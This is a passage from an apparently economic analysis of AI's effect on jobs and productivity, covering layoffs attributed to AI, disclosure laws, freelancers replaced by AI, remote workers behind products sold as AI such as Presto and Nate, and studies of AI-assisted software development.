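| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% | |

AI's share of layoffs more than quadrupled partly because other layoffs fell. Government cuts dropped by 92 percent, from roughly 300,000 to under 24,000. If total layoffs had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 percent. The number of layoffs attributed to AI still more than doubled, to 142,393, but that is fewer than one for every 1,000 American jobs.

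The count can also change sharply from one month to the next. In November 2026 employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). One plan may account for much of this increase. That month Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. If most of those are Procter & Gamble's, a large part of November's AI layoffs are jobs that the company plans to cut over the next four years.

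Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were using AI to present layoffs as good news, when the real cause was weak demand or overhiring. It added that national productivity growth should have sped up if AI were replacing many workers.

In October 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only a little faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. The change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

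Both analyses are now old. Two-thirds of the job cuts employers have attributed to AI since Challenger began counting them in 2023 came in 2026. But there is still no sign of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

### Evidence that some cuts do reflect AI

The strongest reason to believe some of these claims is that AI saves labor in controlled comparisons. The software company's support agents could handle the same number of problems in 12 percent fewer hours with a model that is now very old. If a company saves that much labor and its workload is steady, it can employ fewer agents without shifting work to anyone else.

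Layoffs also provide some evidence. CFi.CN reports research finding that large companies lay off a relatively high share of staff after they adopt AI, and that early-career employees are affected more. This is only a correlation, and companies that adopt AI may also be reorganizing for other reasons. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the layoffs, notes that the companies citing AI in November 2026 included consumer goods makers and insurers. These companies have less to gain than technology companies from advertising AI, which makes their claims somewhat more believable.

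A claim is also easier to believe when it is specific. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast advise employers to name the work that AI changes. Commonwealth Bank did so in a later round of about 120 cuts. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports that automation directly affected six positions, which is believable and much smaller than the headline suggests.

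The layoff counts can also understate AI's effect. A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna mostly did, announces no layoffs. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they expect it to anger their staff or customers.

### Rules on disclosing the cause

By December 2026, three US states had rules requiring companies to report AI's part in layoffs, according to Giella. California's governor signed one of them, SB 951, on September 30. The state already makes employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and the new law requires the notice to include additional information if AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs. The law doesn't change the penalties or which employers must give notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

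New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026. It would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August the bill's sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large employers and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The Senate referred it to a committee. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in July 2025, would require companies to notify the department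 120 days before moving a call center abroad, and to tell callers where an agent is and whether they are talking to AI. In early August 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its tracker of selected federal AI bills, a law on intimate images shared without consent. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Rules like California's depend on the company's own view of why it cut jobs. Commonwealth Bank would have complied by naming its voice bot, and the notice would have been wrong. A company that was moving jobs abroad could also name AI, and the notice alone wouldn't show that it was hiring there.

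The Australian tribunal process came closer to a real check. The Finance Sector Union's *We've held CBA to account* reports that the bank had to explain in writing why its job cuts were not linked to jobs at CBA India, and to answer questions from employees who knew the work. A disclosure law could require companies to give a similar account in numbers, reporting the hours cut for each type of work and the hours added for that work at their other sites and their suppliers in the year before and the year after the cuts.

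## Freelancers replaced by AI, and remote workers behind products sold as AI

Most company productivity figures leave out contractors' hours, which can hide a real gain from AI or create a false one. A company that replaces freelancers with AI may save a lot of human work without raising its output per employee hour. Another may report almost complete automation while contractors handle nearly every order.

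### Company spending before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI replaces freelancers inside particular firms comes from their payments. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracked the bill and company card payments that thousands of companies made through Ramp, the expense-management company where he works, from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He added up what they paid to seven freelance platforms, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and what they paid to OpenAI and Anthropic. He included only firms that had paid a freelance platform in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

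Freelance platforms' share of all spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had paid a freelance platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

These totals can't show that AI replaced freelancers. AI's share of the firms' spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance platforms' share fell, so most of the money spent on AI must have come from somewhere else. Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees. He reasoned that the more a firm spent on freelancers, the more it could save by trying AI.

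He sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022. That share was at least 75 percent in the top group and at most 25 percent in the bottom group. He then used difference-in-differences, the method from the study of support agents, to compare how the groups' spending changed. By the third quarter of 2025, the freelance share had fallen 15 percentage points more in the top group than in the bottom one, and the AI share had risen 0.8 points more.

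Dividing the second change by the first gives the extra AI spending that goes with each dollar cut from freelance spending:

| Freelance share of spending in 2022 | Extra AI spending per $1 less for freelancers | Fall in freelance spending per extra $1 of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | $0.03 | about $33 |
| 50% to 75% | $0.30 | about $3.30 |

Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two estimates. The second is statistically clear only in the last quarter of the data. The first, three cents, doesn't quite fit his other numbers, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about five cents and the 20- to 25-fold saving he describes implies four or five. But this discrepancy is small compared with the tenfold difference between the two groups.

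### Did AI cause the fall?

The three-cent estimate assumes that AI caused the whole 15-point fall. If AI caused only 5 of the 15 points, replacing a dollar of freelance work would cost 16 cents.

There are good reasons to suspect other causes. Few firms spend three-quarters of their money on freelancers, and some were probably in the top group because of one unusual quarter, so their freelance share would have fallen anyway. A young company can also lower its share without dropping any freelancers if it starts paying for rent and advertising through Ramp. Stevens notes that the top group's share was significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so it was falling before ChatGPT existed. He argues that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

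The AI side of the ratio is uncertain too. Stevens left out Google, Microsoft and Meta because he couldn't separate their AI products from the rest of what they sell. He also couldn't see what firms spent on running AI models themselves or on engineers to maintain them. But some of the money that went to OpenAI and Anthropic paid for work that freelancers never did.

Payments also don't show what the firms got for their money. A company that stops commissioning blog posts and buys ChatGPT subscriptions may be writing the posts with AI, or it may have stopped publishing them.

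Job postings provide separate evidence that AI has reduced demand for some freelance work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) finds that postings fell for the work most exposed to generative AI. Freelancers left this work more slowly than postings fell, so each remaining job attracted more bids.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, shows a less uniform pattern. It compares how much people use ChatGPT for 63 kinds of work with how each kind's share of Upwork postings changed between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 of them, the change fits replacement, with heavy ChatGPT use and a loss of share, or light use and a gain. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation gained share. Of the other 20, six gained share despite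 heavy ChatGPT use and 14 lost share despite light use. These are shares of one marketplace's postings, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean more jobs.

Freelance platforms are also a poor guide to employment in general. They cover a small part of the labor market, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that most of the work on them is done by individuals on short contracts, so it doesn't show how teams and firms operate. A firm can stop using a freelancer by not offering more work, whereas cutting an employee's job usually takes a decision and some severance pay.

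Stevens has since co-written a study of employees. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched Ramp payments to employment records for 21,559 American firms. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10 percent more staff over the first two years than similar firms that hadn't yet adopted it. Adopters that spent less showed no clear change. Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster beforehand, so AI may not have caused the hiring. But the result suggests another explanation for the fall in spending on freelancers: some firms may have hired employees to do the work.

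### A saving that lowers output per employee hour

Suppose AI really does replace a company's freelancers. Each year, the company has sales of $1,000,000, uses 10,000 hours of staff time, and buys nothing except $10,000 of freelance writing, which is 250 hours at $40 an hour. It replaces the writers with AI that costs $300 a year, or 3% as much. Its own staff now spend 60 hours a year writing prompts and correcting drafts.

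| | With freelancers | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee hours | 10,000 | 10,060 | +0.6% |
| Freelancers' hours | 250 | 0 | −100% |
| Total hours | 10,250 | 10,060 | −1.9% |
| Sales per employee hour | $100.00 | $99.40 | −0.6% |
| Value added per employee hour | $99.00 | $99.37 | +0.4% |
| Sales per total hour | $97.56 | $99.40 | +1.9% |

The job takes 190 fewer hours of human work, but the most commonly reported productivity figure gets slightly worse. The company never counted freelancers' hours, so removing them can't improve the figure, and the staff's extra hours lower it. Klarna's revenue per employee left out its outsourced support agents for the same reason. Value added reflects the saving, but it would also have risen if the company had found freelancers who charged less.

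Three cents also can't be the whole cost, because the 60 hours of staff time, at $50 an hour, cost the company $3,000, ten times what it pays for the AI. The company still saves $6,700 a year, or two-thirds of the old bill, but that is a threefold reduction, far less than 20-fold. Payment data will always miss the cost of staff time, because salaried staff don't invoice for the hours they spend on prompts.

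### Presto: agents abroad entered the orders

Drive-through ordering provides an example of remote workers behind a product sold as AI. Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants Presto Voice, which was supposed to use AI to take drive-through orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated what Presto had told investors and published its findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine after considering its finances.

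At its largest customer, Presto used another company's technology. It began installing its own version elsewhere in September 2022. This version turned the driver's speech into text for a person, usually in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the driver. It couldn't process any orders without a person entering them. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

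Presto told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its system eliminated human order taking. It also reported that more than 95 percent of orders went through without "intervention". It counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, so an order typed entirely by someone in the Philippines counted as automated. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that investors didn't know "AI is doing NONE of the work".

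This measure made some sense for a restaurant, because its manager wants to know how often an employee has to put on a headset, and the restaurant's output per employee hour can rise even if all the work has moved to another country. The measure is misleading when someone reads it as a measure of AI. In December 2023, after learning of the investigation, Presto also disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85 percent, and that only some of them reached 95.

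### Nate: contractors at the checkout

Nate, a New York startup, offered an app that would buy a product from any online shop with one tap, supposedly by using AI to fill in the size, address and payment details. The SEC has sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors have charged him criminally. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that he has pleaded not guilty and describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head toward trial. The details that follow are the government's allegations.

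In its complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor in February 2020 that the app's automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time and told another that an average order took ten seconds. At that time, people entered virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, as Nate was finishing a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

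Hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines did most of the work for Nate, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Quinn Emanuel adds that a center in Romania later supported them. The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete test purchases, and that Nate kept a list of potential investors whose orders workers should rush. From the fall of 2021, simple bots handled a significant portion of orders, but they worked only on websites that Nate had prepared them for.

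If the allegations are true, Nate shifted work in the opposite direction from the gas stations. Shoppers normally type in their own addresses and card numbers, and Nate moved this unpaid work to paid contractors. This saved customers time, and the service could be worth buying. But it would grow only as fast as the company could hire people, so investors cared whether software or people did the work.

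### Just Walk Out: labeling and checking

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to bill shoppers, who pick up what they want and leave. The Information reported in May 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India were working on the system in mid-2022. They labeled footage to train the system and checked some purchases. Amazon disputed the number but agreed that staff there did both. A related figure, that people had been involved in 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its American grocery stores. Some articles went further and described workers in India watching shoppers live.

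Amazon called these reports "erroneous" in a written reply quoted in *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said that staff had labeled a significant portion of early transactions at the large stores to train the system, after customers had their receipts. People also check a small share of purchases before the receipt goes out, mostly ones where the system's confidence is low. Kumar thought 700 sounded high and wouldn't give the current share.

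This case is much less clear than the other two. Customers heard an Amazon executive compare the technology to "magic", but Amazon had also said publicly that people helped to train the system, and no regulator has accused it of misleading anyone. The figure of 700 probably combines labeling with checking, and only the checking is part of making a sale. Amazon has the number that would settle the matter but hasn't published it.

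### Hours per 1,000 transactions

The share of cases that need a person can't show by itself how much labor a system saves. The time each case takes matters just as much:

hours per 1,000 transactions = 1,000 × share needing a person × minutes per case ÷ 60

Suppose taking a drive-through order requires 1.2 minutes of someone's attention, wherever that person is. For Presto, the table uses the shares from the SEC's order. The last row is a hypothetical system that needs human help only with its hardest cases.

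| | Share needing a person | Minutes per case | Hours per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant employee takes every order | 100% | 1.2 | 20 |
| Presto's first version | 100% | 1.2 | 20 |
| Presto's later version | 70% | 1.2 | 14 |
| Invented system, hard cases only | 5% | 20 | 17 |

The vendor could advertise the last system as 95 percent automated, even though it would need more labor than the one that handled only 30 percent of orders without human help.

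Presto's first version saves no labor in this example and may add some. If restaurant staff had to step in on 15 percent of orders, as the 85 percent average implies, and spent another 1.2 minutes on each, they added 3 hours of work, for a total of 23. The restaurants could still have saved money because an hour of work costs less in the Philippines. There may also have been a real saving in idle time, because remote agents can serve other restaurants when one is quiet, though a restaurant employee with a headset can usually pack bags between orders.

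By the same calculation, if entering a purchase by hand takes three minutes, people need 50 hours to enter 1,000 purchases. At Nate's claimed success rates, only about 5 percent of those purchases would need a person, which would take 2.5 hours.

### Training stage or permanent staff?

Companies often defend human help as temporary, and sometimes they are right, because people have to produce the examples an AI system learns from. Tracking the hours people work per 1,000 transactions is a way to check. During a training stage, the number should keep falling toward a low level. If it levels off while still high, the product depends on continuing human work.

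After the first improvement, the share of Presto's orders that people entered did not fall much. It was about 70 percent in the advanced version from June to December 2023, and in February 2024 the company still reported at least 70 percent, according to Restaurant Dive. Part of the reason may be that agents stepped in before the AI could finish, which also kept it from learning from unusual orders, as Presto's chief executive argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. If so, 70 percent overstates the share of orders the AI couldn't have handled.

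The company then introduced a version that relies on a restaurant employee, rather than a remote agent, when it gets stuck. This version's remote hours per 1,000 orders are zero by design, so showing whether the AI has improved also requires counting the time restaurant employees spend helping it. At Nate, if the allegations are true, automation was close to zero both in early 2020 and 16 months later.

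The total number of remote workers is a bad measure of how much human work each transaction takes. A thousand people work about 160,000 hours a month. If Amazon's stores had handled a million shopping trips a month, that would be almost ten minutes per trip, and a cashier would have been quicker. With 100 million trips, it would be about six seconds per trip. A growing company can also hire more remote workers every year while each transaction takes less of their time.

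Averages across all sites can also mislead. Suppose each site handles the same number of orders and needs 20 hours of work per 1,000 orders in its first six months, then 2 hours after that. If a company doubles its number of sites every six months, half of them are always in the first stage, so its average stays at 11 hours and it seems to make no progress. An average can also improve just because a company closes its most difficult sites. Amazon removed Just Walk Out from large American grocery stores, where layout changes would have required a lot of retraining, and expanded it in small shops at airports and stadiums. The share of purchases that people check could fall for that reason alone. It's better to follow the same sites from the day they open.

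Hours spent labeling training data should be counted separately from hours spent checking receipts. Labeling resembles a product development cost, which a company can spread over every later sale, while checking a receipt is a cost of that one sale. But if a system needs new labels whenever a store rearranges its shelves, labeling is a running cost too.

### Robotaxis with remote assistants

Remote help can be permanent and still leave a large saving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses remote assistants who give guidance when a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked road, but the car still drives itself. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026, Waymo said about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in the United States.

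Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 rides a week, so remote assistance took about 1.8 minutes per ride, including the time assistants spent waiting for a question. If a human driver needs 25 minutes per ride, counting the trip to the passenger, remote assistance takes about 7 percent as much labor as the driving it replaces.

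Besides the 70 assistants, robotaxis need people to clean them, charge them and collect them when they break down. A taxi driver would have done some of this work between rides. If all of it added ten minutes of labor per ride, which is a guess, the total would be about 196 hours per 1,000 rides, less than half of the driver's 417.

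## Software development: more code and who checks it

Programmers usually save small code changes, called commits, and bundle them into a pull request, which is a proposal to add something like a new feature or a bug fix. Colleagues review the code and either ask for corrections or merge it into the main version. Later, the team packages many merged changes into a release that users can install. AI now writes much of the code at the start of this process. If people at later stages spend more time checking and repairing that code, part of the gain is work shifted to them.

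### Early experiments on individual developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, these companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which then worked like autocomplete. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, though the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant on its own.

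At Microsoft, reviewers approved Copilot users' pull requests somewhat more often. They also wrote 23 percent more comments on each one, but the margin of error was about 55 points either way, so their workload per pull request could have gone up or down a lot. At Accenture, attempts to compile code succeeded 17 percent less often.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies, among other things, whether AI is speeding up AI research, got a much worse result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports in an update that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to make them faster. They overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points,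 so they thought it was saving them roughly 20 percent of their time.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the original ten and 4 percent less for the newcomers, though both results could be due to chance. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

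A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to 9.5 hours each and the other three to two hours each. AI would save 27.5 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5 percent.

The reluctance only shows that developers expect AI to save a lot of time, and the first trial showed how wrong that expectation can be. But AI improved a great deal during 2025, and METR thinks developers were probably benefiting more from it by early 2026.

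METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be right, because AI lets people quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one.

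Even the value estimates are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### A company that ordered twice the output

Company records let researchers study AI's effects without relying on developers' memories or asking anyone to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on what they could spend on AI tools.

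Active developers at the company opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the study of support agents, comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest accompanied heavier use. Heavier use may partly be a result of high output rather than its cause.

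He and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the company lies between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, depending on how much of the growth shared by all developers was also due to AI. They seem too confident in the lower figure. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't started yet, give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, and neither is statistically significant. But by 2026 there was hardly anyone left who hadn't started, so these methods had few people to compare AI users with.

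The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, as they can when they know the target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. The increase in bug fixes is ambiguous because the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

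The gain also varied with the age of the code. It was 44 percent in repositories started since 2022 and only 12 percent in older ones, where it could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, got slower.

The company also has to pay for the AI. Average spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a developer costs $10,000 a month, the April spending adds less than 9 percent to that cost.

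### Reviews with and without people

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

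| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore probably didn't do twice as much work. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, and only approvals without comments doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, covering 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end.

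AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size. This time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how many hours reviewers spent.

In this company, then, the larger danger is that less human checking lets through faults that somebody has to deal with later. The evidence so far is reassuring. If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors, developers should now be undoing more changes, but the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same place than to open a new feature there. If an AI reviewer catches the same faults as a person, the company has saved the reviewer's time without passing the work to anyone. Reviewers who approved changes without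 comment may never have caught much.

That reply is fairly convincing for sudden failures but less so for slow ones. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people now read the code. Code that works but is hard to change may cause no trouble for years. The number of undone changes can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady. That number rose 1.4-fold per developer, and each undone change is extra work even though total output rose faster.

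Figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software teams, look much worse. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites the company's data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose 243 percent and the median review took 442 percent longer. These are relative changes without starting levels, and the teams may have changed in other ways too. Faros also benefits when companies worry about problems that its product measures. Still, He and colleagues had no data on incidents, so their study can't rule out a similar rise at the company they studied.

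### Why experiments on individuals miss colleagues' time

Reviewers usually work for the same company as the person who wrote the code, so a company-wide measure of output per hour includes their time. An experiment that gives AI to randomly chosen individuals can miss the extra reviewing completely, because it also slows the people without AI.

Suppose everyone on a team of ten works 40 hours a week. A pull request takes three hours to write and one hour of a colleague's time to review, so each person writes ten and reviews ten a week. Then five people get an AI tool that cuts writing time to an hour and a half, and the whole team still shares the reviews equally.

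| Time to review AI-written code | Weekly output with AI | Weekly output without AI | Gain the experiment finds | Gain if all ten get AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17.8 | 8.9 | +100% | +60% |
| 2 hours | 14.5 | 7.3 | +100% | +14% |
| 2.5 hours | 13.3 | 6.7 | +100% | none |

Both groups spend the same number of hours reviewing, so the experiment shows a doubling in every row, even the last, where the team's total output doesn't change. The estimate of 1.46 by He and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it compares AI users with coworkers who may have been reviewing the AI users' code. The company-wide figure of 2.09 avoids this weakness because it includes everyone's output.

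A better experiment would randomize whole teams whose members mostly review one another's code. Everyone would get AI in a third of the teams, nobody would in another third, and half the members would in the rest. Comparing the first two groups would show the gain for a whole team. Comparing people without AI in the mixed teams with people in the teams without AI would show how much time AI users take from their colleagues. The researchers would divide the number of changes still in use six months later by the total hours spent writing, reviewing and repairing code.

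Microsoft assigned access to Copilot by team for 1,130 of the 1,746 developers in its trial, with about six people per team, and individually for the rest. But Cui and colleagues pooled the two groups, and their measure of output leaves out the hours reviewers spent.

Team experiments are also less precise, since 1,130 developers make only about 180 teams. Few teams would now accept six months without AI, and METR expects that even assigning individual developers to work entirely with or without it would make more of them refuse to take part. A company could instead give some teams a stronger coding agent six months before the others. That would measure the benefit of better AI, which may now be more useful to know than the benefit of having AI at all.

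Short experiments are easier to run. In one registered by Bennett (2026), *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, participants at a company's sites in India do 14 set programming tasks in one day. That is too short to show how well the code holds up over time.

### Volunteers who maintain open-source software

Companies build on open-source software, which anyone can use and propose changes to. Many of the maintainers who decide on those changes are volunteers. Their hours, like customers' hours, don't appear in any company's figures.

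AI can save time overall and still leave maintainers with more work. Suppose a change used to take three hours to write, a maintainer needs one hour to review it, and maintainers accept one in two. Each accepted change takes six hours of writing and two of reviewing. Now AI cuts the writing to 20 minutes, but people send in more careless proposals and maintainers accept only one in five. An accepted change now takes 1 hour 40 minutes of writing and five hours of reviewing. The total falls from 8 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes, but the maintainers' review time rises from two hours to five.

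There is some evidence of this pattern, but not enough to quantify it. He and colleagues cite research finding that maintenance is falling to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, and that project teams accept pull requests from AI agents less often than those from people. They also cite a study of developers' complaints about "an endless stream of AI slop".

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that the number of merged pull requests in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has risen well above its earlier trend since the start of 2025. Some of that growth must come from people working alone on their own projects, who create no review work for others.

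### From code written to software people use

The main part of Demirer and colleagues' study measures how much of AI's effect on one stage of software development carries over to the next. They combined public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on when each one adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without the data showing it. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

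| | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The often-quoted contrast between 180 percent more coding activity and 30 percent more releases isn't quite like for like, because only the first figure includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rose about 145 percent, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

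The economists explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage combines material from the stage before with human work such as reviewing and testing. They fitted it to the autocomplete results. If G is the factor by which output at one stage has grown, the factor at the next stage is

next G = (0.75 ÷ G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The cube reflects how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of human work. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives multipliers of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. If AI produced unlimited code and nothing else changed, the formula would give only 9.5 percent more releases. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, probably because they also help with later stages. As AI takes on more of the reviewing and testing, the gap between code and releases should narrow.

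The model is very simple, and two of its numbers come from only five data points. The measurements also weight every developer equally, so people who seldom write code have a large influence on the results. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, made 23 percent more commits afterwards.

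The most serious problem is that a release with twice as many new features still counts as one release, so bigger releases may explain part of the apparent shrinkage.

App store data provide a partial check on whether anyone uses the additional software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New releases also increased in Google's app store and the Chrome extension store. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores, as measured by downloads or, for Apple, by the number of user ratings. The share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

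Demirer and colleagues infer that the extra apps haven't given users a better choice either. That goes a little too far, because the number of new apps that attract users can grow even as their share falls. If new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may have found an app that suits them better, even if they don't spend more time on apps. Others may have spent longer searching through apps that nobody uses. The economists also point out that good new apps may go unnoticed because people have limited attention. Since these figures cover only new apps, they can't show whether AI has improved existing apps or the software that companies write for their own use.

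## What executives report and what company accounts show

The cases so far come from a few companies, many of them unusually eager to use AI. Surveys of executives cover a more typical mix of companies from across the economy. They suggest that AI's effects on productivity were still small at the end of 2025 and came mostly from extra sales, with hardly any job cuts.

### Perceived gains and implied gains

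For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. The median company had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million.

The executives estimated how much AI had changed various results at their company over the past 12 months, and how much it would change them over the next 12. They chose from ranges such as 1 to 5 percent, which the economists converted to midpoints. One question asked directly about output per worker, and the average answer is the perceived gain. Separate questions about revenue and employment give another estimate:

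implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If an executive thinks AI raised output per worker by 3 percent but changed neither revenue nor staff numbers, the perceived gain is 3 percent, but the gain implied by revenue per worker is zero.

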